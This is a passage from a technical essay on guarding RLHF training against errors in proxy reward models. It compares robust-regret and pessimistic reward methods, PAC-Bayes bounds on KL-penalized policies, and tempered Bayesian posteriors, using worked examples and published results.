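The middle term picks out a high-scoring answer that the policy rarely gives, because that is where the policy might be missing the most reward.

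Suppose two answers have proxy scores of 1 and 0, the budget is 2, and the policy chooses the better-scoring answer with probability w. When w is at least 0.5, the worst-case value is w − 2w = −w. The robust-value policy therefore splits the probability evenly, and it would do the same if the two scores were swapped. Worst-case regret is 3 − 3w when w is below 0.75 and w when it is above, so the robust-regret policy chooses the better-scoring answer with probability 0.75.

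| Budget δ | Robust value: probability of the better-scoring answer | Robust regret: probability of the better-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With a budget of 1 or less, errors cannot reverse the ranking, so minimizing robust regret means always choosing the better-scoring answer. Above 1, the policy that maximizes robust value jumps to an even split, while the policy that minimizes robust regret moves there gradually. The difference arises from errors that understate the better-scoring answer. If that answer's true value is 3 instead of 1, an even split loses 1.5 compared with always choosing it. Robust value does not count that loss, because the policy still does well in absolute terms.

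Robust regret can be a more cautious criterion than robust value. Suppose each score may be off by up to 1, independently of the other. The adversary then lowers both rewards by 1 whatever the policy is, so the policy that maximizes robust value always picks the better-scoring answer. The policy that minimizes robust regret picks it with probability only 0.75, because the true values might be 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0. Minimizing robust regret leads to randomizing whenever each answer could be strictly better than the other, whether or not the adversary has to share a budget among answers.

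### When regret is the riskier criterion

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that if the proxy ranks every answer correctly, robust regret yields at least as much true value as robust value with the same budget. But with a correct ranking, maximizing the proxy without hedging is better still, so the theorem shows only that robust regret loses no more true value than robust value does when hedging is unnecessary.

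Robust value can do better than robust regret when the ranking is wrong. In the running example, suppose d is worth −10 instead of 5 and the budget is 15, just enough to cover that error. The robust value policy plays all four actions equally often and is worth −1.75. The robust regret policy plays d with probability 0.45 and is worth −3.82. Both do badly because this set does not depend on the base distribution π0, under which d is rare. As the budget grows, both policies approach the uniform distribution, which for a language model would mean random text. Training avoids this in practice because it starts at π0 and adjusts only answers that the current model has written.

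The paper also analyses sets that weight each error by how well the data cover the answer. If π0 supplies the weights and the average absolute error is at most k, the worst-case value is the expected proxy minus k times the largest ratio π(x)/π0(x). Quantilizers maximize this guarantee, so with k = 0.15 robust value selects the quantilizer with q = 0.2, which plays d one time in twenty. Robust regret over the same set plays d with probability 0.6 and c with probability 0.4, because d might be worth 20 as well as −10. If d is worth −10, that policy is worth −5.2. Robust regret can therefore favour playing rare, high-scoring actions more often when the set allows large errors in both directions.

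### Robust regret in training

The paper applies robust regret to a language model by sampling 16 answers to each prompt and adding a bonus to the scores of answers with both a high proxy score and a low probability. The experiments trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on the prompts of a public dialogue dataset. The proxy agreed with a stronger, held-out reward model on 85.7 per cent of answer pairs. The baselines included two standard reinforcement-learning methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. The table gives the highest improvement over the initial model on the held-out reward, averaged over five runs.

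| Method | Peak held-out reward | KL from π0 at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Robust regret, bonus to one answer | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Robust value | 0.79 | 33.3 |

Robust value did worse than no protection, which supports the criticism that it is too pessimistic, at least for this set of rewards. But the version of robust regret that follows the formula most literally, giving the whole bonus to a single answer, also did worse than PPO and GRPO. Much of robust regret's advantage therefore depends on how the algorithm spreads the bonus and adjusts the budget. The ensemble's poor result is weak evidence about ensembles in general, because its five members were smaller than the proxy the other methods used.

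The difference between the methods also depended on the quality of the proxy. They performed similarly with a larger proxy that agreed with the held-out model on 95.2 per cent of pairs, as expected, since there was little error left to hedge against.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

A reward model can also learn pessimism directly. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimize

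(reward of an optimized policy − reward of a reference policy) + c × (prediction error on the preference data).

The first part lowers the scores of whatever the optimized policy produces. The second keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons, so the effective uncertainty set consists of reward models that explain the data about equally well. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, each reward model can contain arbitrary constants that change the maximin policy. Subtracting the reference policy's reward removes them.

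Training two models against each other is often unstable, so Xu and colleagues use best-of-n sampling as the optimized policy. For any reward model, picking the highest-scoring of n samples is already the best a policy of this kind can do, which means only the reward model needs training.

They then used PPO to train a one-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, with and without a KL penalty. They used a larger language model to judge the summaries against human-written ones.

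| Reward model | Win rate with penalty (%) | KL with penalty | Win rate without penalty (%) | KL without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 11.6 | 40.8 | 114.0 |

The KL penalty helped the policy trained on the ordinary reward model but limited the one trained on the pessimistic model. This fits the view that the penalty compensates for missing information about where the reward model errs. If the scores already account for that uncertainty, the penalty counts it a second time. The result fits less well with the idea that staying near π0 is valuable in itself, since a policy with a KL divergence of 114 from π0 did as well as one with a divergence of 9.

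The best win rates in the two rows differ by less than a point, though in a direct comparison the judge preferred the pessimistic model's summaries 57.2 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that a KL penalty is unnecessary in this task, but it does not show that removing the penalty brings a large gain. Training without the penalty was still limited, because PPO made only one pass through the data, which is a form of early stopping.

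π0 also remains part of the method. During fine-tuning, the opponent chose the best of 64 samples from a base model, and such a policy has a KL divergence from that model of at most about 3.2. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers only policies of this type. It bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of any other best-of-n policy that the data cover well, provided that the true reward is among the candidates. The PPO policy at a divergence of 114 lies far outside this class, so its good performance is an experimental finding without a guarantee.

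### The charge of over-pessimism

Xu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty penalizes some policies too little and others too much, because divergence from π0 is only a rough measure of uncertainty. A policy may move far from π0 merely by phrasing things differently, even if the reward model scores those phrasings accurately. They add that including a KL penalty would weaken their theorem, but the theorem gives an upper bound, and a looser bound does not necessarily mean a worse policy.

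*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* raises the same objection to penalties on the probability of each token, and instead measures distance in the reward model's internal representation. It trains the reward model to compress each answer into a representation that keeps mainly what predicts human preferences. In that representation, answers that exploit the reward model are outliers relative to the initial model's answers. The method penalizes these outliers but not other changes in wording. The paper proves that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective within the representation, so it too amounts to a choice of uncertainty set. If training discards a feature that matters, an answer can be bad in that respect without being an outlier, and the penalty will miss it.

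### Choosing the size of the set

Every method here has a parameter that sets the degree of pessimism, and its value rarely comes from theory. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* sets θ equal to the policy's KL coefficient β for simplicity, which makes the variance penalty λ = 1/(2β). With β = 0.01, which worked for Coste and colleagues in reinforcement learning, this gives λ = 50, but λ = 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n experiments. *A Unifying Lens* reports no experiments that could show which value is closer to optimal.

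A fixed formula also requires the variance to match the reward model's real uncertainty. Standard training makes this harder because it records only which answer won a comparison, so a choice that 51 per cent of people would make looks the same as one that 99 per cent would make. The paper recommends training on degrees of preference instead. If p has a heavy lower tail, the average of exp(−r/θ) may be infinite, so the paper suggests using a low quantile of the reward distribution.

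Xu and colleagues took their coefficient from earlier work. The value their theorem requires grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, but it also depends on the range of true rewards and the richness of the class of reward models, which are hard to know in practice.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the budget grow in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from π0, and justifies this with the inequality behind the KL penalty's guarantee. The KL divergence then measures how much to distrust the proxy, but doesn't directly restrict the policy. The inequality's other term depends on the unknown errors under π0. The paper treats this term as a constant and chooses the budget's rate of growth by trial.

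Those trials used the stronger reward model to compare settings. A developer with such a model could use it to tune β or decide when to stop training. Because no method in the paper's main comparison had a KL penalty, the results do not show whether robust regret would beat a penalty tuned with the same information.

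## PAC-Bayes bounds and the Gibbs posterior

Robust methods usually leave the degree of pessimism to trial and error. Statistical learning theory contains an argument for a KL penalty whose strength depends on the amount of data. The argument applies when the proxy is an average over n independent samples and sampling noise is the only error. Suppose 100 randomly chosen judges each score the actions a, b, c and d on a scale from 0 to 1. U(x) is the average score these judges give x, and V(x) is the average the whole population of judges would give.

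A PAC-Bayes bound guarantees that, with high probability, every policy's true value is at least its expected proxy reward minus a term that grows with the policy's KL divergence from a prior. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The decision-maker fixes the prior before seeing the data, and here it is the base distribution π0. Statisticians call the policy chosen afterwards the posterior, although Bayes' rule need not connect it to the prior, as Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) point out in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*.

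### Why a guarantee for one action is not enough

For an action picked before the data arrive, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(x) ≥ U(x) − √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 100 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, the deduction is 0.12. This guarantee does not cover the action with the highest score, because the scores determine which action that is. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives the standard fix, the union bound. The chance that at least one of M guarantees fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so replacing log(1/δ) with log(M/δ) makes all M hold at once, with a total failure probability of at most δ. For four actions, the deduction rises to 0.15.

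Every action has the same deduction, so the action with the highest score also has the highest guarantee. So far, sampling noise gives no reason for soft optimization. PAC-Bayes bounds replace log M with a KL divergence, so they also work when there are infinitely many options, such as all possible weights of a neural network.

### The proof

The proof starts from an inequality used earlier to interpret the KL penalty as a hedge. For every policy π and every pattern of errors,

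true value ≥ expected proxy − β KL(π‖π0) − β log A,

where A is the average of exp((U(x) − V(x))/β) under π0. Statisticians call this step a change of measure, because it limits the error under π by a quantity that depends only on π0. In the adversarial argument A was unknown. If the errors are only sampling noise, A is unlikely to be large.

Hoeffding's inequality also implies that, for each action x, the expected value of exp((U(x) − V(x))/β) over draws of the n samples is at most exp(1/(8nβ²)). Averaging over actions with weights π0 preserves this bound, so the expected value of A is also at most exp(1/(8nβ²)). This step requires π0 to be independent of the samples.

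By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, A is at most exp(1/(8nβ²))/δ, and substituting this limit gives

true value ≥ expected proxy − β KL(π‖π0) − β log(1/δ) − 1/(8nβ).

The bound holds for all policies at once because A does not depend on π. It therefore covers a policy chosen after seeing the scores.

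### A penalty set by the sample size

Only the first two terms on the right depend on the policy, and together they are the KL-penalized proxy. The Gibbs policy, usually called the Gibbs posterior in this setting, therefore has the best guarantee. Flynn and colleagues note that taking π0 to be the policy that generated the data gives the penalty behind several standard reinforcement-learning methods, including PPO.

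The last term grows as β shrinks, so β should not be too small. For a policy with a given KL divergence, the best choice is

β = 1/√(8n(KL + log(1/δ))),

which makes the total deduction √((KL + log(1/δ))/(2n)). The best β is thus proportional to 1/√n. The decision-maker has to fix β before seeing the data, but a version of the bound that David McAllester introduced in 1999 avoids the choice. It uses the same square root with log(2√n/δ) in place of log(1/δ). According to *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025), it is a classic result that a Gibbs posterior with a suitable temperature also optimizes McAllester's bound.

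Dividing the running example's scores by 5 puts them on the judges' scale, where they become 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. The table applies McAllester's version of the bound with δ = 0.05.

| Policy | Expected proxy | Deduction, n = 100 | Guarantee, n = 100 | Deduction, n = 10,000 | Guarantee, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.15 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.020 | 0.13 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.022 | 0.44 |
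| Gibbs policy, β = 1 before rescaling | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.022 | 0.50 |
| Always d | 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.025 | 0.97 |

Always playing d incurs only 0.04 more in deductions than the Gibbs policy and gains 0.47 more in expected proxy reward. Rescaling turns this Gibbs policy's β of 1 into 0.2, which would be the best value only with a sample of fewer than one judge. With 100 judges, a reasonable β to fix in advance is about 0.02, and at that value the Gibbs posterior plays d almost every time.

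The penalty matters only when the scores are close. If d scored 0.42 instead of 1, the Gibbs posterior with 100 judges would play c about seven times as often as d, because π0 favours c by 19 to 1. With 10,000 judges and the same scores, it would play d more than 900 times as often as c.

The decision-maker can avoid a lottery even in a close call by dividing the failure probability among the actions in proportion to π0. The deduction for x is then √(log(1/(δπ0(x)))/(2n)), and all four guarantees hold together with probability at least 0.95. As with the corrected scores in Bayesian correction, no lottery can beat the best single action. In the close call with 100 judges, c's guarantee is 0.247 and d's is 0.225, so the decision-maker always plays c. The best guarantee from the linear bound with β = 0.02 is almost the same, at 0.246. The randomizing therefore comes from the form of the bound,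 although the data and the prior do justify some caution about rare actions.

### Records that show only one action

Each judge in the example scores every action, but records of past decisions usually show only the outcome of the action taken. Flynn and colleagues review bounds for this case. The analyst weights each outcome by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking that action to the old policy's. If the ratios can be as large as 1/ε, McAllester's deduction becomes 1/ε times as large.

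If π0 made the past decisions, the ratio for d can reach 100. With 100 records, the deductions then rise from 0.19 and 0.23 to 19 and 23, on a scale that ends at 1. The best β also becomes 100 times as large, and the Gibbs posterior barely departs from π0, playing d with probability 0.015. Finite data are now a strong reason for softness, but the guarantee is vacuous because the scale already implies it. Restoring roughly the earlier deductions would take about a million records. Bounds that use the variance of the estimates grow more slowly, with √(1/ε).

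Analysts often cap the ratios. If rewards are never negative, capping can only lower the estimated rewards, so a lower bound on true value stays valid. A cap of 10 reduces d's average estimate from 1 to 0.1, which is below c's 0.4. The decision-maker would then prefer c, but would still choose a single action. If past decisions never covered what the new policy does, more records of the same kind will not help. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

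### What the bound leaves out

V in the bound is the score that unlimited sampling would give. If the whole population of judges overrates d, sampling more judges only makes the decision-maker more confident in d. The recommended β shrinks towards zero while the systematic error stays the same, so under this argument the penalty disappears even when a persistent error would justify keeping it.

Choosing the prior after seeing the data also breaks the guarantee. Suppose 1,000 options are all truly worth 0.5, and each of 100 judges scores each option 0 or 1 at random. The highest average will be around 0.66. If an analyst then puts the whole prior on the winner, the KL divergence is zero and the bound deducts only 0.12, which guarantees a value of at least 0.54 for an option worth 0.5. A uniform prior fixed in advance raises the deduction to 0.22 and gives a correct guarantee of 0.44.

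However, a prior that ignores the data can be useless when there are many options. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform prior over 20-token prompts gives any single prompt a KL divergence of 230. With 100 samples, the deduction exceeds 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) recommends more informative priors for this reason. One legitimate way to get such a prior is to split the data, learning the prior from one part and calculating the bound on the other.

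The constants are also loose. McAllester's square-root bound simplifies a tighter one, which Flynn and colleagues also give. In the example with 100 judges, the tighter bound raises the guarantee for always playing d from 0.77 to 0.90 but leaves the Gibbs policy's guarantee at 0.34. A decision-maker who took β from the looser formula would optimize too softly.

*Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) reports that most known bounds for the Gibbs posterior become vacuous when the temperature β falls below 1/n. On easier data, the posterior still performs well at such temperatures. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) shows how to detect these cases by tracking the average training error as β decreases. If the error is already low while β is large, the posterior fits the data without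 moving far from the prior, and a bound that uses this information can stay informative at a much smaller β. The right temperature therefore depends on the data as well as on n.

### Three sources of error in training on human feedback

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply the theory to language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer measures the training objective with a learned reward, on n prompts with K responses each. Tang and colleagues bound the gap between this measurement and the same objective with the true reward, averaged over all prompts and responses. They split the gap into three parts:

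| Part of the error | Upper limit | Shrinks with more prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ) · (1 + 1/√K) · √((KL + log(8/δ))/(2n)) | Yes |
| Reward shift | √(1 + χ²) × the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution | No |
| Clipping | β × the average amount that clipping removes | No |

Developers estimate the KL penalty from the log ratio log(π/π0) of sampled responses, and often clip that ratio at ±τ so that rare responses do not dominate the estimate. A low τ reduces sampling noise but changes the objective. Tang and colleagues derive a rule for choosing τ to minimize the overall upper bound. With a failure probability of 0.05 and four responses per prompt, the rule implies clipping about 14 per cent of responses for 1,000 prompts and about 1.4 per cent for 100,000 prompts.

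The reward-shift limit is the earlier chi-squared bound on proxy error. It is 0.36 if the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the policy is as far from π0 as the running example's Gibbs policy. The sampling part is at most about 0.04 if βτ is small and a developer uses 10,000 prompts, with one response each, to pick the best of 20 saved versions of a model. The sampling part, which the PAC-Bayes argument bounds, may therefore be the smallest part of the error.

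The KL divergence in the sampling part also differs from the one developers penalize in training, because it compares distributions over the model's parameters rather than over responses. Picking one of 20 saved versions adds log 20, or about 3, however far that version's responses have moved from π0. The sampling part therefore gives no direct reason to keep responses close to those of the initial model. The reward-shift part does, because Tang and colleagues assume the reward model's training data came from the initial model, so χ² grows as the policy's responses move away from that model's.

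### Informative bounds for large models

Recent bounds give useful values for language models by measuring how many bits it takes to describe the change fine-tuning makes to the parameters. The prior gives more weight to changes with shorter descriptions, so the KL divergence for a single model is roughly the compressed length of its change in bits, times log 2.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify models that classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, they could store the change made by fine-tuning in as few as 80 bits. On a dataset of 300,567 examples, their most compressed judges had certified error rates between 16.9 and 22.6 per cent. The bound for a standard fine-tuning method was 100 per cent, because its changes took 0.8 million to 28 million bits. Compression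 raised the measured error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. The method also gave informative bounds on a dataset of only 792 examples.

These certificates assume that the model being judged and the distribution of prompts stay fixed. If a developer trains that model using the judge's scores as a proxy reward, the model's outputs change and the certificate no longer applies.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) give a lower bound on the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and programming. They trained a teacher model without a KL penalty, then transferred its abilities to a student with very few adjustable parameters. With 440,000 to 2.5 million training prompts per domain, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 per cent above the base model's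 and within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's measured accuracy. A simple change to the weights was enough for the guarantee, which did not limit how far the model's responses moved from π0. The guarantee does not hold if the tasks in use differ from those in training, unless labelled examples of the new tasks are available.

*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) uses its bound as a training objective. The theorem allows for dependence between successive steps of a task, and the number of trajectories it requires grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For an earlier bound, the number grew with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.99, the two factors are 100 and 100 million. On simulated walking robots, the method performed about as well as the standard algorithm it builds on, and its guaranteed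 return rose during training. But Zitouni and colleagues had to let the prior follow the policy, because otherwise the KL term grew so large that it pulled the policy back and hindered learning. Their penalty therefore keeps each policy near recent ones instead of near a trusted base distribution.

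## Tempered Bayesian updating when the model is wrong

A PAC-Bayes bound covers only sampling noise, so the penalty it recommends fades as data accumulate. More data cannot help if every hypothesis the decision-maker considers is false. One response is to let the data count for less. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis θ by its likelihood, the probability that θ gives to the observed data. A tempered posterior first raises the likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

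posterior(θ) is proportional to prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η.

Statisticians call η the learning rate. Setting it to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. The formula has the same form as the Gibbs policy, which suggests that soft optimization might be right for a Bayesian who doubts their model.

### A coin example

Suppose a coin lands heads 80 times in 100 tosses, and its chance of heads, θ, has a uniform prior. The likelihood is θ^80 (1 − θ)^20. Raising it to the power 0.1 gives θ^8 (1 − θ)^2, the likelihood of 8 heads in 10 tosses.

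| | η = 1 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of heads | 0.794 | 0.750 |
| 95 per cent interval | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| Probability that the coin does not favour heads | Below one in a billion | 3.3 per cent |

The right η depends on how the model is wrong. If 100 recorded tosses are independent, tempering with η = 0.1 discards nine-tenths of the evidence. But if someone recorded each toss ten times, there were only ten tosses, and η = 0.1 corrects the mistake exactly.

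### Why the form is exponential

Tempering also works without a likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with a loss that measures how badly θ fits each observation. For a median, for example, the loss can be the distance between θ and the observation. They require that updating on two observations in turn give the same result as updating once on the combined loss of both.

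In a simplified version of the argument, a loss of l multiplies the prior by some factor g(l), and the requirement means that g(l₁)·g(l₂) = g(l₁ + l₂). The only continuous decreasing solutions are g(l) = exp(−ηl) with η positive. In the full argument, the posterior minimizes expected loss plus a divergence from the prior, and the requirement forces that divergence to be KL. Minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound gives the same formula.

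Every positive η passes this test. In ordinary Bayesian updating, probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the scale of the likelihood. A loss has no natural scale, so η depends on the units of the loss, just as β depends on the units of the proxy. Bissiri and colleagues therefore treat choosing the scale as a separate calibration problem.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that a generalized posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and terms that do not involve θ. Tempering a normal likelihood with known variance meets this condition, because raising the likelihood to the power η is equivalent to dividing the variance by η. In other cases, they interpret the generalized posterior as a rule for choosing at random among actions, with η as part of the decision-maker's preferences.

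### A regression where ordinary Bayes fails

Bayesian updating can fail to settle on the best available model when all the models are wrong, although statisticians often expect it to succeed. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give a simple counterexample in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They toss a fair coin for each data point. If it lands tails, the point is exactly (0, 0); if heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is normal noise centered on zero. The candidate models are polynomials of degree up to 50, including the flat line y = 0, which is the best prediction. Every candidate wrongly assumes the same amount of noise at every x.

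With 100 points, ordinary Bayes overfitted badly, although half of the points lay exactly on the right line. The posterior mixed curves that agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so its averaged prediction was sharp at zero and spread out elsewhere. This mixture describes the uneven noise better than any single candidate can, so Bayes' rule favours it even though the individual curves are far from the flat line.

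In their main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen used 50 or 100 separate input variables, of which only four mattered. Ordinary Bayes did very well when the noise was even, but with uneven noise it selected too many variables, predicted badly and was overconfident. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed more data with 100 variables than with 50. They infer that with an unlimited number of variables it might never recover, but the simulations do not prove this.

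Their remedy, SafeBayes, learns η from the data. For each candidate η, it goes through the data in order, forms the tempered posterior from the points so far, and computes the average loss of a single hypothesis drawn from that posterior in predicting the next point. It then selects the η with the lowest total loss. SafeBayes scores single draws because scoring the averaged prediction would favour an η near 1, where the mixture of bad curves predicts well as a whole.

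SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 in the polynomial example and predicted well. In the main experiments, it did far better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when the model was right. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. In the supplement to the 2017 version, they add that SafeBayes cannot handle some kinds of misspecification.

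### Setting η from the size of the error

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive η from an assumption about how wrong the model is. They suppose that ideal data follow the model, but that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version. Instead of conditioning on the observed data exactly, they condition on the ideal data lying within some KL divergence of them. If that limit is unknown and has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the resulting "coarsened" posterior is approximately a tempered one with

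η = 1/(1 + n/α).

The n observations then count as only ηn observations, which never exceeds α. For a nearly fair coin, a corruption that shifts the share of heads by ε corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2ε², so Miller and Dunson set α = 1/(2ε²). A shift of 0.02 gives α = 1,250.

Suppose that a coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with equal prior probability, and that 51 per cent of 100,000 tosses land heads. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, the probability that the coin is fair is about one in two million. Under the coarsened posterior it is 96 per cent, because corrupted data could easily account for one percentage point. If 56 per cent land heads, the coarsened posterior probability that the coin is fair falls to 0.4 per cent.

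This also shows how extreme η = 0.1 was in the first example. With 100 tosses and an expected shift of 0.02, η would be 0.93. An η of 0.1 corresponds to an expected shift of about 0.21.

The same rule can be written as a KL penalty on the average log-likelihood per observation. Its coefficient is

β = 1/(ηn) = 1/n + 1/α.

The 1/n term reflects sampling noise and vanishes as data accumulate, leaving the 1/α term, which reflects corruption. Fixing η at 0.1 gives β = 10/n, which also vanishes, so a fixed η only delays overconfidence. Miller and Dunson's rule preserves some caution however much data arrives, but the decision-maker has to supply α. If the corruption is smaller than expected, the posterior stays needlessly vague.

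### Choosing η without knowing the error

Most methods try to infer η from the data. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compared SafeBayes with three other methods. The most reliable one used resampled data to adjust η until the posterior's intervals contained the best-fitting parameter as often as they should. In some cases the model was too wrong for any method to work.

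Small mistakes in η can matter. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) varied η from a quarter of its calibrated value to four times it. Intervals were too wide at the lower settings and far too narrow at the higher ones. The paper proposes a method that does not need η. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, keeps η but derives a formula that tends to give smaller values, to reduce the risk of overconfidence.

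A method that appears to learn η from the data may not do so. One proposal is to choose the smallest η for which data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that in a standard linear regression with unknown noise variance and a conventional uninformative prior, the check's result depends only on η, the sample size and the number of variables, so the choice of η is settled before any data arrive. In Le's simulations, the method picked the lowest η available, and intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of new observations contained 97 to 99 per cent.

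Testing predictions on held-out data may not settle the choice of η either. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that η hardly affects predictions once the sample is large enough for the posterior to concentrate. After 8,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, for example, the predicted chance of heads is 0.7999 with η = 1 and 0.7994 with η = 0.1. If the best available model gives miscalibrated predictions, tempering will not fix them. Grünwald and van Ommen's results are consistent with this, because their posterior failed to concentrate at the sample sizes where SafeBayes helped. The theorem also excludes coarsened posteriors, which never concentrate.

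### Repairing the model instead

Tempering changes how much weight the data get but doesn't correct the model. Giordano (2026), in *Generalized Bayes and heteroskedastic errors*, admires Bissiri and colleagues' framework but argues that regression with uneven noise exposes its shortcomings. If we fit a straight line to a large sample of Grünwald and van Ommen's data, for example, the usual formula gives the right variance for the intercept but only half the right variance for the slope. The intercept therefore needs η = 1 and the slope needs η = 0.5, but a tempered posterior has a single η for both. A model that allowed different noise at x = 0 would get both variances right.

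Miller and Dunson agree that modelling the corruption is best when doing so is easy. They defend tempering for cases where nobody understands the corruption well enough to model it, or where a complete model would be too complex to use. Wu and Martin add that a model broad enough to fit any data would be excessive when the question concerns only one or two quantities.

The same choice arises with a proxy reward. If a designer knows that a reward model overrates long answers, correcting that bias is better than discounting every score equally. Tempering is more useful for errors that nobody can describe.

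### Spreading belief and spreading action

The formulas for a tempered posterior and a Gibbs policy match term by term.

| Tempered posterior | Gibbs policy |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis θ | Action x |
| Prior | Base distribution π0 |
| Log-likelihood | Proxy U |
| Learning rate η | 1/β |
| Probability that θ is true | Probability of playing x |

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use this match to interpret KL-penalized training of a language model as approximating a posterior, with the reward as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong KL penalty as a modest update on that evidence. The interpretation is still used, for example in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof that the two distributions are identical.

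Korbak and colleagues want a spread-out policy mainly because maximizing reward alone would make a language model produce only its highest-scoring text. They argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so this reason has little to do with proxy error. If they are right, variety is part of what people want, and a complete account of true value would include it. They acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on settings such as β.

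The analogy fails in the last row of the table, because a posterior describes what the agent believes and a policy describes what it does. After the 100 tosses, an agent with η = 0.1 gives heads a probability of 0.75 on the next toss. If it can bet on either side at even odds, it should always bet on heads, which it expects to win 75 per cent of the time. If it bet on heads only 75 per cent of the time and on tails otherwise, it would expect to win 62.5 per cent of the time.

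Suppose we interpret the running example as inference. Exactly one of the actions a, b, c and d is acceptable, π0 gives the prior probability that each is the acceptable one, and U is the log-likelihood. The Gibbs policy with β = 1 is then the ordinary posterior, in which d has the highest probability, 0.35. Always playing d succeeds 35 per cent of the time, whereas drawing an action from the posterior succeeds only 29 per cent. Tempering with η = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 2, makes c the most probable action, at 0.32, so the agent should then always play c.

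Tempering can therefore make an agent more cautious, but it still never needs to randomize to maximize expected value. In the earlier example of Bayesian correction with 1,000 observations, setting η = 0.1 would make those observations count as 100, and the agent would switch from always playing d to always playing c.

### What the analogy would need

McAlinn and Takanashi identify assumptions that would make the Gibbs formula a rule for action. They assume that the decision-maker penalizes departures from π0 as well as expected loss, and that when a problem consists of independent parts with additive losses, the best policy treats each part separately. Within a broad family of divergences, only KL satisfies these assumptions. Chi-squared divergence fails because 1 + χ² multiplies across independent parts, so two parts with a divergence of 1 each have a joint divergence of 3 instead of 2.

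This result determines the form of the penalty, but it assumes that departures from π0 should be penalized. It also takes the loss as given, so it does not explain why an imperfect proxy would justify a penalty. An adversary who responds to the policy would justify one, but the case for randomizing would then depend on the adversary rather than on the analogy with inference.

The proxy would also have to measure evidence. In a tempered posterior, a log-likelihood difference of 1 means that the data are e (about 2.7) times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. A reward model trained on comparisons comes close, because under the Bradley–Terry model a score difference of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring response with odds of e to 1. But those odds apply to winning one comparison and don't measure how strong the evidence is that the response has higher true value.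 To set β as Miller and Dunson set η, a designer would need a model of how proxy scores arise from true values and an estimate of how far that model could be wrong. The designer would then have a better-founded belief about V, but would still need a separate reason to act on it by choosing at random.

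## Information-processing costs as a rival explanation

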